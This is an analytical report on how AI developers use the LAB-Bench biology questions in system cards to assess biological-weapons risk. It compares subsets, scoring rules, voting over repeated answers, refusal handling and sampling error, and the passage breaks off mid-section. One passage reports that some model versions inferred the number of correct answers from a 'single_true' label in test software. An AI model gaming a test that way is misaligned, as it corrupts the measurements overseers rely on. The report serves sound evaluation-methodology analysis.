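# How AI developers use LAB-Bench in their biology risk reports, and what can be compared

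## Biology risk reports and the LAB-Bench questions

LAB-Bench, short for the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, is a set of 2,457 multiple-choice questions about the everyday work of biology research. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that wants to build AI systems that can do science, published it in July 2024 to find out how useful language models had become to biologists. By September, OpenAI had quoted scores on two parts of LAB-Bench in a safety report, as evidence of how far a new model could help someone do dangerous laboratory work. Other developers have since quoted LAB-Bench scores for the same purpose. They do not all use the same parts, mark the answers in the same way or compare the model with the same group of people, so two LAB-Bench percentages may measure rather different things.

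### System cards

Developers publish these safety reports, usually called system cards, with their models to report test results and risks. xAI calls them model cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.8 is typical. It covers tests the company ran before release, including tests of the model's capabilities related to chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page holds cards for new models and for updates to existing ones.

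The developer writes the card itself, and it chooses the tests, runs them and decides which results to publish. In the 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic says it withholds some weapons-related results and thresholds because they are sensitive. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the research centre Simula compares cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and addresses the open question of how much an outsider can verify.

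Public question sets look like a partial remedy. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies. Around 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's were benchmarks, by which they mean question sets that a computer can mark. Parts of LAB-Bench were among the three most common benchmarks. In their view, the great advantage of benchmarks is that no other kind of test makes it easy to compare numbers over time and between companies. Such comparisons are valid only if the companies run the same questions in the same way.

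### Why developers test laboratory skill

*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk* (2025) gives two reasons for Anthropic's attention to biology. A virus can spread far beyond its first target, so the worst case is unusually bad. The materials have also become easier to get, with cheaper synthetic DNA, standard kits and ordinary laboratory machines.

A person needs more than facts and materials to do biology experiments. A protocol (the written recipe for an experiment) often fails the first time someone follows it, and nothing in the text explains why. Part of what that person lacks is tacit knowledge. Anthropic's examples are the subtle visual cues an experienced worker uses to judge when a reaction is ready, and the unwritten steps in a protocol.

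Whether a model supplies this kind of help can affect which safeguards its developer requires. In September 2024 OpenAI rated its model o1-preview a "medium" biological risk. On the company's scale at the time, medium meant meaningful help for people who were already experts, while high meant enough help for someone with basic training, such as an introductory university course, to create a threat. In its *o1 system card*, OpenAI ruled out help to non-experts on the grounds that making a biological threat takes hands-on laboratory skills which the models cannot replace. Luca Righetti, who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, pointed out in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) that if OpenAI had reached a rating of high, its own commitments would have stopped it from releasing the model until it had added safeguards. Anthropic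 sets a similar threshold, requiring its stricter protections when a model could significantly help people with, for instance, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

So a developer needs some way to tell whether its model can coach a beginner through practical work. The most direct test is to give beginners laboratory tasks, some with the model and some without, and compare how many succeed. Such trials are expensive, and Ho and Berg were not surprised to find none in the cards they read. Questions about protocols and DNA are a cheaper substitute. OpenAI described its LAB-Bench scores as an early indicator of success with laboratory tasks, and was then developing full laboratory tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory.

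The few laboratory trials so far suggest that the substitute is a loose one. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people carried out fairly basic protocols, some with a version of its model Claude and the others with only the internet. It found no sign that the model helped. Everyone did surprisingly well, which hints that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many suppose, though the pilot was too small and its tasks too basic to settle much. The research group Active Site later ran its own trial. Its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology*, reports no large effect of AI on beginners' laboratory work and some signs of a modest one. Many experts had expected a larger effect. Active Site wrote that when its study began, there was a considerable gap between what benchmark scores suggested and what models could achieve in a laboratory.

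### What FutureHouse built, and for whom

In *LAB-Bench*, FutureHouse's announcement of the questions, Rodriques (2024) wrote that they were meant to measure whether a model can do the tasks that research consists of, whereas most scientific tests at the time measured what a model knows. Rodriques claimed that matching humans on every part of LAB-Bench is necessary for an AI system to be a valuable scientific assistant, but not sufficient. Rodriques also claimed that high accuracy on one especially hard part, the CloningScenarios, is probably sufficient by itself, at least for an assistant to molecular biologists.

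Neither claim mentions weapons, which are closer to the funder's concerns. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,946,250 over two years to FutureHouse for benchmarks of how well language models perform biology research and development, and it placed the grant under its work on potential risks from advanced AI. (Eric and Wendy Schmidt also supported FutureHouse's research.) Despite the funder's interest in risk, LAB-Bench is a test of usefulness. Ho and Berg point out that FutureHouse did not design it to measure risky abilities, and Righetti, whose employer had paid for it, makes the same point about the cloning questions. Building some viruses might take easier cloning than the questions demand, and some weapons involve no cloning.

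The two purposes are connected because much of the skill is the same. A model that can help a graduate student work out why an experiment failed can give the same help to someone who intends harm.

### The eight subsets

LAB-Bench has eight subsets of questions. The *LAB-Bench* page of Inspect Evals, an open collection of ready-to-run AI tests on a UK government code site, lists the number of public questions in each.

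| Subset | What the model has to do | Public questions |
|---|---|---|
| LitQA2 | It finds a fact that usually appears in one particular research paper. | 199 |
| SuppQA | It finds information in the supplementary material of a paper. | 82 |
| FigQA | It reads a figure from a biology paper and reasons about it. | 181 |
| TableQA | It reads a table from a biology paper and reasons about it. | 244 |
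| DbQA | It looks up particular entries in biological databases. | 520 |
| ProtocolQA | It works out what went wrong in a laboratory protocol. | 108 |
| SeqQA | It reads and manipulates DNA and protein sequences. | 600 |
| CloningScenarios | It works through long, multi-step problems in molecular cloning, which is the cutting, joining and copying of pieces of DNA. | 33 |
| **Total** | | **1,967** |

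In ProtocolQA, the model receives a protocol that contains a mistake and has to find the mistake. Short descriptions of the task can mislead, since Rodriques lists it under designing protocols and Inspect Evals lists it under writing them.

The subsets also differ widely in size. SeqQA and DbQA together make up 57% of the public questions. CloningScenarios makes up less than 2%, and one more right answer raises a model's score on that subset by three percentage points. Rodriques expected each CloningScenarios question to take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes, which helps explain why there are so few.

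FutureHouse published 1,967 of the questions, 80% of the total, and kept the other 490 private because of what AI researchers call contamination. Language models are trained on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, and that text can include a public test and its answers. A model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. FutureHouse can use the private questions to check for this. If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally hard private ones, the public ones were probably in its training data.

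Developers who download LAB-Bench get only the public questions, which are open to contamination. The question counts in OpenAI's o1 card, 108 for ProtocolQA and 33 for CloningScenarios, match the public counts exactly. FutureHouse's human scores come from the full set, including the hidden questions. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), a paper on a tool that finds scientific evidence for AI agents, lists public-set results and the human scores in one table, with a note on the difference. The mismatch probably matters little for the large subsets, provided that FutureHouse chose the hidden questions more or less at random. It may matter more for CloningScenarios, where the public set lacks 8 of the 41 original questions.

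### What the questions look like

FutureHouse made the questions multiple choice because in 2024 it did not trust models to mark free-text answers reliably in most of the subsets. Every question includes the option "Insufficient information", which lets a model decline to answer instead of guessing. The same set of answers can therefore produce a score for accuracy, precision or coverage, depending on how one counts the refusals.

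None of the three examples below comes from LAB-Bench, but they have the same build.

A planted-error question takes a sound protocol, changes one detail and asks how to fix the resulting problem. For example, a protocol might say to shake baker's yeast in sugar broth overnight at 65 °C and then measure how cloudy the broth is. The broth stays clear, and the question asks which change would fix this: growing the yeast at 30 °C, doubling the sugar, shaking the flask faster, or measuring the cloudiness with a different colour of light. The right answer is 30 °C, since 65 °C kills yeast. In *LABBench2*, the paper on a successor to LAB-Bench, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) give a changed incubation temperature as their example of a planted error. Ho and Berg doubt that planted errors resemble the ones people make, and add that anybody with bad intentions could look up the correct protocol.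 The second objection seems weaker, because a beginner with the correct protocol may still misread it or do a step badly, and need someone to say which step it was.

Some sequence questions require only counting and simple arithmetic. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. A question might ask what percentage of the letters in ATGCGCTTAA are G or C. There are two Gs and two Cs among ten letters, so the answer is 40%. This is easy to work out by hand, but with several hundred letters it is easy to make a mistake, and a biologist would use software. Laurent and colleagues found that, on their newer sequence questions too, tools especially help models with calculations like this one.

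A figure question might show a bar chart of the height of bean plants after three weeks under red, blue and white light. Each colour has two bars, one for plants with fertiliser and one for plants without. The bars show heights of 12 and 8 centimetres under red light, 15 and 6 under blue, and 18 and 10 under white. The question is under which light the fertilised plants grew more than twice as tall as the others. The answer is blue, although white has the tallest bar. The model gets only the picture, so it has to match the shading to the legend, read six heights off the axis and compare three ratios. Rodriques calls such questions "multi-hop", and suggests that FigQA may have been so hard for the models of 2024 because they had to pick out several elements of one figure.

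The yeast example also shows the first of two weaknesses that FutureHouse reported. A person who knows nothing about yeast, but knows that water at 65 °C scalds, could well pick the right answer. According to Rodriques, a model can likewise beat random guessing by eliminating unlikely options, without knowing how to deduce the answer. The second weakness is that the CloningScenarios were so laborious that the human testers often did not think them worth their time, so the human score may be unreasonably low for trained molecular biologists.

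LAB-Bench has also become dated. When it came out, every available model scored well below the human testers on every subset, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly above them on one measure of TableQA. By 2026, models had come close to the maximum or passed the human score on several subsets, according to Laurent and colleagues, several of whom had made the original questions. They also listed ways the questions had been made easier for the models of 2024: the questions were multiple choice, the DNA sequences were included in the question text, and each figure was supplied without the rest of its paper. Their successor benchmark has more than 1,900 tasks and drops the answer options, and many tasks require the model to find the paper or sequence itself. On comparable families of tasks, current models' accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on LAB-Bench.

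## Which parts of LAB-Bench each developer reported

Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic have used four of LAB-Bench's eight subsets as evidence of risk: ProtocolQA, CloningScenarios, SeqQA and FigQA. OpenAI began with two subsets and dropped one within three months. Anthropic reported all four for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. By then, OpenAI was using only ProtocolQA and had removed the answer options from its questions.

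### OpenAI's move to open-ended questions

OpenAI (2024) reported scores on ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios in its September system card for o1-preview and o1-mini, under the heading "Wet lab protocols" (wet lab work is hands-on work with chemicals and living material). OpenAI used both subsets in their original multiple-choice form and gave no human score for comparison. It did not explain why it chose these two subsets over the other six.

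A developer may have run a subset that its card does not mention. In the same card, OpenAI said it had run several other biology and chemistry tests for context, but left out their results.

OpenAI changed both entries in its card for the full o1 model, published in December 2024. It rewrote the 108 ProtocolQA questions to require short written answers, which it called "harder and more realistic" than multiple choice. It also recruited 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience to answer the new version. It dropped CloningScenarios without giving a reason.

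OpenAI may have dropped CloningScenarios from its December card because the test was not showing much progress. In September, the new models had done about as well as the older GPT-4o on the cloning questions, though they had clearly beaten it on ProtocolQA. There were also only 33 cloning questions. The December card had several new tests of troubleshooting, including virology questions from the nonprofit SecureBio and a public test called BioLP-Bench, which OpenAI described as similar in format to the rewritten ProtocolQA. No dedicated cloning test replaced CloningScenarios.

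OpenAI's system cards have included ProtocolQA Open-Ended ever since, but not always with a human score for comparison. The table shows five of these cards.

| Date | Model | Subsets | Format | Human baseline in the text | Part of the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview and o1-mini | ProtocolQA, CloningScenarios | Multiple choice | No | Risk |
| December 2024 | o1 | ProtocolQA | Open-ended | Yes | Risk |
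| February 2025 | Deep research | ProtocolQA | Open-ended | No | Risk |
| June 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | ProtocolQA | Open-ended | No | Risk |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, updated | ProtocolQA | Open-ended | Yes | Risk |

The cards for o3 and GPT-5.2, which came out between the February 2025 and June 2026 cards, also include ProtocolQA.

### Why ProtocolQA stayed

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (February 2025) covers a model that browses the web for many steps before it answers. Such a model can look up the answers to a public test while taking it, even if they were not in its training data. OpenAI acknowledged this problem for published tests in general, and said it was working on ways to block websites that contain answers and on new tests that had never been online. It still kept ProtocolQA Open-Ended in its list of tests.

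By 2026 OpenAI had its own troubleshooting test, TroubleshootingBench, which avoids the problem. Scientists wrote down protocols they had used in the laboratory, and had to substantially change several steps of any that came from a publication. They then wrote three questions about each of the 52 protocols, with every question describing a mistake and the failed result. OpenAI contrasts this with ProtocolQA Open-Ended, whose protocols are well known and whose errors it calls "egregious". TroubleshootingBench therefore seems the better test of tacit knowledge, but OpenAI runs both. One advantage of keeping ProtocolQA Open-Ended is that OpenAI has used its 108 questions throughout the series of cards.

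*GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the card for new versions of two GPT-5.6 models, gives OpenAI's fullest explanation for testing these skills. The company suspects that learning laboratory work, "especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting", is one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to create a known biological threat. ProtocolQA Open-Ended is one of four tests of those skills that OpenAI uses to judge whether a model could give a novice meaningful help.

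This is a better argument for ProtocolQA than the one from 2024, when OpenAI called its LAB-Bench scores an early indicator of success in the laboratory. OpenAI now names a specific obstacle and chooses tests relevant to it. The argument may also help explain why OpenAI dropped CloningScenarios, since a person can plan much of a cloning experiment with software and without hands-on laboratory skill. However, OpenAI does not draw that conclusion in the card, and it made the argument almost two years after dropping the cloning questions.

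OpenAI has explained more fully why it dropped other biology tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, retired two tests of biological design and described what was wrong with them. One asked the model to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target from a group of five. The model was not supposed to know how many of the five were right, but some versions worked it out from a label in the test software that contained the phrase "single_true". The other test scored the model's DNA designs against another program's predictions, so a higher score might only have meant that the model had learned to copy that program's mistakes. A similar explanation for CloningScenarios would show whether OpenAI dropped it because the questions were faulty or because the company no longer wanted to test cloning.

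OpenAI kept ProtocolQA Open-Ended after retiring those two tests. It is in the contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 30, 2026), along with the three other knowledge and troubleshooting tests from the previous Rosalind card. Four new tests, including one on whether coronaviruses can enter cells, replaced the two retired ones. In the November card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI groups its biology tests by the level of danger they help to assess, and the main headings do not name the individual tests.

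### Risk or general capability

All five results in the table are in the cards' sections on severe risks. This placement reflects how OpenAI uses the results, and the questions could often fit in other sections. The clearest example is OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a life-science research model that only approved organisations can use. OpenAI divided its biology tests into "beneficial capability" tests, which measure how good the model is at the work it was built for, and tests of abilities that could contribute to severe harm. ProtocolQA Open-Ended is in the risk group, while Labwork Bench, which also involves troubleshooting and which OpenAI built from real laboratory protocols, is in the beneficial group.

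This is consistent, since the same advice can serve either purpose. But it means someone looking for evidence of what a model can do in a laboratory should read both parts of a card.

Anthropic has used LAB-Bench both to assess risk and to measure general capability. For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, it included LAB-Bench in its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The same section of the system card covers trials of whether the models help people plan to acquire a biological weapon, long virology tasks, and a test of whether the models can get around DNA order screening. LAB-Bench was one of many sources of evidence, and most of the others were more directly about weapons. Anthropic has since also reported FigQA as a general capability, outside the risk section.

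Even when two developers use the same subset for the same purpose, they do not describe the test equally well. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks three cards against STREAM, a list of details developers should disclose about a test. OpenAI's o3 card at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its ProtocolQA test. The Claude Opus 4 card at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria for LAB-Bench, and did no better on any of its other tests.

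### xAI's late start

xAI came to LAB-Bench later. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated in August of that year, has no LAB-Bench results. For biology, xAI used three other public tests: BioLP-Bench, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge called WMDP, and the text questions from the Virology Capabilities Test. It said that it put biological weapons first because they could do harm on the largest scale and because current models make them significantly easier to create. That is a reason for testing biology, but it does not explain why xAI preferred these tests to LAB-Bench.

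xAI tested skills fairly similar to those OpenAI tested. BioLP-Bench tests whether a model can find the error in a laboratory protocol, and OpenAI had also reported it, alongside ProtocolQA Open-Ended, in the o1 card. In August 2025, BioLP-Bench was a more promising starting point than LAB-Bench for comparing the two companies on troubleshooting.

For Grok 4, xAI used only questions without images, which excludes FigQA because its questions depend on figures. When xAI began reporting LAB-Bench in November 2025, it chose FigQA, ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios. OpenAI had dropped CloningScenarios almost a year earlier.

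The developers also differ in which version of a model they test. A model with safety training may refuse a biology question that it could have answered. In September 2024, OpenAI reported both subsets for its models before and after safety training. xAI removed Grok 4's safeguards before testing for dangerous abilities. For the updated GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI set the reasoning effort to its maximum to find the upper limit of what they could do, so most users would see weaker performance.

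### The subsets left out

TableQA and the three subsets on looking up facts (LitQA2, SuppQA and DbQA) are missing from all five OpenAI cards in the table, from the four subsets Anthropic reported for Claude 4 and from the three xAI reported. OpenAI's reasoning would make it easy to justify leaving out the three lookup subsets, because if the main obstacle for a novice is the practical work, a test of looking things up is a poor measure of the danger.

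It is harder to explain why Anthropic and xAI left out TableQA, since both reported FigQA. One subset tests reading tables and the other tests reading figures. These are similar skills, and neither has much to do with tacit knowledge, so it is not obvious why only one should count as evidence of risk. The developers may have chosen FigQA because it left much more room to measure progress. The best model of 2024 already matched the human testers on one measure of TableQA.

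## How multiple-choice answers become a score

The test software sends the model each question from the developer's chosen subsets, with lettered options including "Insufficient information". The model usually writes some reasoning and then a letter. The software looks for the letter, checks it against the answer key and records the question as right, wrong or declined. The developer then divides one count by another to get a percentage, and the choice of counts can change the result a great deal.

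Grading problems can also affect scores. According to *Section 6*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic replaced the model that graded its image tests, including FigQA, because the old grader had formatting failures. It then retested its earlier models with the new set-up. Without the retests, some of the apparent progress between models might have come from the change of grader.

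### Accuracy, precision and coverage

Inspect Evals gives three scores for LAB-Bench. A question counts as answered if the model picks anything except "Insufficient information".

- accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions
- precision = correct answers ÷ questions answered
- coverage = questions answered ÷ all questions

Accuracy therefore equals precision × coverage. A model that answers every question has 100% coverage, so its accuracy equals its precision.

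Suppose two models have the same knowledge of biology and take a test of 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones. Each question has four options besides "Insufficient information". Both models get 48 of the easy questions right. On the hard questions, the first model guesses among the four options and gets 10 right, the number expected by chance, while the second chooses "Insufficient information" for all 40.

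| Model | Answered | Correct | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 100 | 58 | 100% | 58% | 58% |
| Cautious | 60 | 48 | 60% | 80% | 48% |

The cautious model scores 22 points higher on precision and 10 points lower on accuracy, although the two models have equal knowledge. A developer could probably remove most of the difference by instructing the cautious model to always pick an answer.

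In *EMBL AI Librarian*, giving GPT-4o a literature search tool similarly raised its precision on DbQA, the database subset, from 42.8% to 53.8% but lowered its accuracy from 20.0% to 17.7%. On the 520 public questions, those percentages correspond to 104 correct out of 243 answered without the tool, and 92 correct out of 171 answered with it. The model gave 72 fewer answers but only 12 fewer correct ones. The researchers consider this kind of trade-off desirable because the model declines to answer when it has little evidence instead of guessing.

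On SeqQA, by contrast, GPT-5.4 answered almost every question when it had the same tool. Its accuracy rose by 11.3 points, but its precision rose by only 2.8 points. About three-quarters of the gain in accuracy came from answering more questions.

The choice between accuracy and precision can therefore determine whether a model scores above people. FutureHouse's human testers had an accuracy of 79% and a precision of 87% on ProtocolQA, so a model that answered every question and got 82% right would be above them on accuracy but below them on precision. xAI reports accuracy in its *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 and its *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6. OpenAI called its September 2024 results a "pass rate", and Anthropic called its results for the Claude 4 models a "score". Neither company explained how it counted declined questions.

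### Guessing and weak options

With four options, random guessing gets a quarter of the questions right. One way to allow for this is to rescale the score so that chance becomes zero and a perfect result stays at 100%. If *a* is the accuracy and *c* is the accuracy expected from chance, the corrected score is (*a* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*). The bold model's 58% becomes 44%.

*PROOF* (2026), which tests how reliably language models know facts, includes this correction, and one of its results shows how the correction can mislead when a model is cautious. The lowest accuracy among its 18 models was 6.58%, below the 8.64% expected from chance, because the model chose "I don't know" on most questions. Its corrected score was therefore negative.

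Guesses are often better than random, as the yeast question showed. Rodriques noticed this most clearly in CloningScenarios. Some models beat chance on precision by declining the hard questions and guessing on the easier ones, without being able to deduce any of the answers.

For example, suppose each of the 33 public cloning questions had four options besides "Insufficient information", and 12 of the questions had two options that were obviously wrong. A model that could not solve any of the questions might decline the other 21 and guess between the two remaining options on these 12. It would get about six right. Its precision would be about 50% (6 of 12), twice the 25% expected from guessing among all four options, and its accuracy would be about 18% (6 of 33).

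Accuracy gives this model no credit for declining, but weak options can still raise its score. If the same model guessed on the other 21 questions too, it would get about 11 right in total, or 34%. In September 2024, most of the models OpenAI tested got 13 right, or 39%. A score of 39% on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can plan a cloning experiment. The number of weak options in this example is invented, so the example does not show that OpenAI's models were guessing.

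Rodriques concluded that writing good wrong options is important and difficult, and that people should check multiple-choice results by grading open-ended answers. OpenAI's open-ended ProtocolQA provides no options, so a model can't answer by elimination.

### Many attempts at one question

Language models usually answer with some randomness, so the same model may pick B on one attempt and D on the next. In September 2024, OpenAI dealt with this by sampling 32 answers to each question and grading only the most common one, a method called consensus@32.

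Taking a vote across repeated attempts can raise a score considerably. Suppose that on six questions out of ten, a model picks the right option 60% of the time and spreads its other answers among the wrong options. On the remaining four, it picks the right option 20% of the time and one particular wrong option 60% of the time. A single attempt at each question would score 44% on average. With 32 attempts, the vote almost always gives the right answer on the first six questions and the wrong answer on the other four, so the score is about 60%. Voting can also lower a score, if the model picks a wrong option slightly more often than the right one on many questions.

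OpenAI may also have given half a mark when two options tied for first place, though it did not publish such a rule. Before safety training, o1-preview scored 74.5% on 108 ProtocolQA questions. That matches 80.5 right answers, since 80 would give 74.1% and 81 would give 75.0%.

Consensus is a stricter measure than counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeds. On a different test, a set of "creative biology" questions from SecureBio, Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45 over repeated attempts but scored 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic preferred the average, because someone planning harm could not tell which of the 30 answers was correct. That objection does not apply to consensus@32, because anyone can ask a question 32 times and take the most common answer without knowing any biology, although few users would do this.

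### Example questions and thinking time

Anthropic reported its LAB-Bench results for the Claude 4 models "with k-shot prompting", which means the prompt contains *k* example questions with their answers before the real one. The examples show the model what form the answer should take, and may affect how often it declines to answer. Anthropic did not give the value of *k* for LAB-Bench or say where the examples came from. It used ten examples for a virology test in the same card. If the LAB-Bench examples came from the public questions, this would matter most for CloningScenarios, where ten examples would be almost a third of the subset.

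Many models also have settings for how long they think, so a model's name alone may not be enough to identify what a developer tested. Anthropic tested each Claude 4 model in both standard and extended thinking modes where possible, but does not state in its written account of LAB-Bench which mode the published scores came from. xAI gives its LAB-Bench scores for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 at "high" effort. Among its older models, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes one version that thinks first and another that responds directly, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers a model with two modes, one of which uses a single agent.

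### Safeguards and refusals

A model may also refuse to answer, which is different from choosing "Insufficient information". A refusal contains no letter, so the developer needs a rule for scoring it. If a model refuses 5 of the 108 ProtocolQA questions and gets 80 right, it scores 74.1% if refusals count as wrong and 77.7% if they are left out.

xAI used both rules in the original version of its Grok 4.5 card, xAI's *Model Card* (2026) of July 14, on tests outside biology. On an internal test of AI development work, it left out the two tasks, of 29, that GPT-5.6 Sol refused. On CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce crashes and build exploits for known software weaknesses, it gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 0.0% because the model refused everything. Six days later xAI published a revised card, using other developers' own results without safeguards where it could. Claude Opus 4.8 now had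 78.1%.

The rule in *MuLA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand long audio recordings, is much clearer. Refusals and empty replies count as wrong, and the total is always the full 5,038 questions. A separate figure gives the share of questions that received a valid reply, which was 94.5% for one model and above 97% for the rest. (Confusingly, the name for this share is also "coverage".)

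Refusals probably did not affect OpenAI's 2024 scores much. On ProtocolQA, o1-mini did slightly better after safety training, and o1-preview did slightly worse. The model version mattered more. The final o1-preview scored 81%, while a nearly final version, also with safety training, scored 73.1%.

Anthropic tested several versions of each Claude 4 model, including "helpful-only" versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Its decision-makers received a report with the scores of all these versions, but the scores in the card are for the released model unless noted otherwise. Claude Sonnet 4 refused part of one virology task, so Anthropic used a helpful-only version for that part. Anthropic does not mention any refusals on LAB-Bench.

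xAI's account of its safeguards changed between the two versions of the Grok 4.5 card. In the original, xAI did not say whether safeguards were on for LAB-Bench, and it said that they were on for WMDP, the set of questions about hazardous knowledge. In the revision, it said that all the biology and chemistry tests ran without safeguards unless otherwise stated. Every score stayed the same to a tenth of a point. The likeliest explanation is that xAI corrected a mistaken description, but safeguards that never interfered with these questions would produce the same result.

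It is also unclear which safeguards xAI switched off. They include filters around the model and training the model to refuse, and by default xAI reports results for the final released version.

The table compares the settings that the three developers gave for their LAB-Bench results.

| Setting | OpenAI, o1-preview and o1-mini | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | xAI, Grok 4.5 (revised card) and Grok 4.6 |
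|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the score | Pass rate | Score | Accuracy |
| Attempts per question | 32, with the most common answer marked | Not stated | Not stated |
| Examples in the prompt | Not stated | Yes, number not stated | Not stated |
| Search or biology software | Not stated | None | Not stated |
| Thinking setting | Not stated | Not stated | High |
| Safeguards | Results before and after safety training | Released model | Off |
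| Rule for refusals | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### xAI's pooled score

xAI's "LAB-Bench practical MCQ" (MCQ stands for multiple-choice questions) combines questions on protocols, sequences and cloning. Grok 4.5 scored 71.1% and Grok 4.6 scored 80.7%. xAI does not give the scores for the separate subsets, the number of questions or the weight of each subset.

The weights could make a big difference. If xAI used all the public questions in ProtocolQA, SeqQA and CloningScenarios, there were 741, of which SeqQA supplied 600. Take a model that scores 79% on protocols, 85% on sequences and 67% on cloning. If every question counts equally, its pooled score is

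(108 × 79% + 600 × 85% + 33 × 67%) ÷ 741 = 83.3%.

If every subset counts equally, the pooled score is (79% + 85% + 67%) ÷ 3 = 77.0%. The same answers give two results more than six points apart.

The published percentages don't show which method xAI used. Both match a whole number of correct answers out of 741 (527 for Grok 4.5 and 598 for Grok 4.6), as they would if every question counted equally. But so would about three-quarters of all percentages with one decimal place.

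If every question counts equally, the pooled score depends mostly on SeqQA. A 12-point rise on SeqQA alone would be enough to explain the whole improvement from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6. Between the same two models, xAI's score on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA fell from 87.0% to 79.6%. A fall of that size on the multiple-choice version would lower the pooled score by only about one point.

SeqQA combines several types of task. FutureHouse originally reported results for each type, while Inspect Evals reports a single average. Laurent and colleagues found that scores on their newer sequence questions varied widely between skills. Models did worst at tasks such as designing primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark where copying should start, and they warned that an overall score can hide such weaknesses.

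The pooled score also cannot extend xAI's results from November 2025, because xAI used FigQA then and did not use SeqQA. On August 17, xAI listed "LAB" among the results it had corrected in the Grok 4.6 card. That correction probably had nothing to do with LAB-Bench, because the card uses "LAB" to mean the Legal Agent Benchmark.

### Sampling error

A test with few questions gives an uncertain score even if the developer publishes every setting. The questions are a sample of all the similar questions that FutureHouse could have written, and another sample might have suited the model better or worse. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the usual estimate of this uncertainty is the standard error:

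standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors above and below the score, and that distance is the margin. A score of 79% on the 108 ProtocolQA questions has a standard error of 3.9 points and a margin of about 8, so the interval runs from roughly 71% to 87%. A score of 46% on the 33 CloningScenarios questions has a margin of about 17 points, so the interval runs from 29% to 63%, though the formula is only approximate for a set this small. The margin for a difference between two models must be calculated separately.

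For precision, *n* is the number of questions the model answered, so declining questions makes the score less certain. The imaginary model that answered 12 cloning questions and got six right has a precision of 50%, with a margin of about 28 points. The resulting interval, about 22% to 78%, includes the 25% expected from random guessing.

Repeated attempts do not solve this problem. Sampling 32 answers to each question makes the result vary less if the developer reruns the test, but there are still only 33 cloning questions.

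The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which is doubtful for SeqQA. Laurent and colleagues describe it as a set of formulaic tasks, and a model that cannot do one type of task will probably get many similar questions wrong. For a score of 85% on 600 questions, the formula gives a margin of about 3 points, but the true margin is probably larger.

Pooling reduces the margin only if the large subset carries most of the weight. In the example with 79%, 85% and 67%, the pooled score has a margin of just under 3 points when every question counts equally. The margin is about 6 points when every subset counts equally, because the 33 cloning questions then carry a third of the weight.

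## Protocol troubleshooting as multiple-choice and as open-ended questions

In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 81% on ProtocolQA in multiple-choice form. In December, OpenAI removed the answer choices from the same 108 questions, and the model scored below 42% when it had to write its own answers. A ProtocolQA score therefore means little unless the reader knows which form the developer used and, for written answers, how the developer marked them.

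### Scores on the multiple-choice version

OpenAI reported consensus@32 scores, which come from the most common of 32 answers to each question. xAI later published multiple-choice scores for three versions of Grok.

| Developer | Model | Multiple-choice ProtocolQA |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 57.4% |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, before safety training | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, after safety training | 67.6% |
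| OpenAI | o1-preview, before safety training | 74.5% |
| OpenAI | o1-preview, nearly final version | 73.1% |
| OpenAI | o1-preview, final version | 81% |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 76% |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | 79% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 79% |

The final o1-preview scored 24 points higher than GPT-4o, about twice the margin of error for a difference between two scores on 108 questions.

Scores have barely changed since then. Grok 4.1 came out 14 months after o1-preview and scored two points lower, which is about two questions. The vote over 32 answers may have given o1-preview a few extra points, so the lower score does not show that Grok 4.1 was weaker. FutureHouse's human testers also had an accuracy of 79%. The last fifth of the questions may be very hard, or some of them may have debatable answers. Either way, the multiple-choice version no longer seems to distinguish between strong models.

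Anthropic's ProtocolQA results for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 belong with this group, not with the open-ended scores below. But a difference of a few points between a Claude model and one in the table could come from the example questions in Anthropic's prompt.

### One question in both forms

Each ProtocolQA question gives a faulty protocol and its result, and asks how to fix the procedure. Here is an invented question of the same kind, about a classroom experiment:

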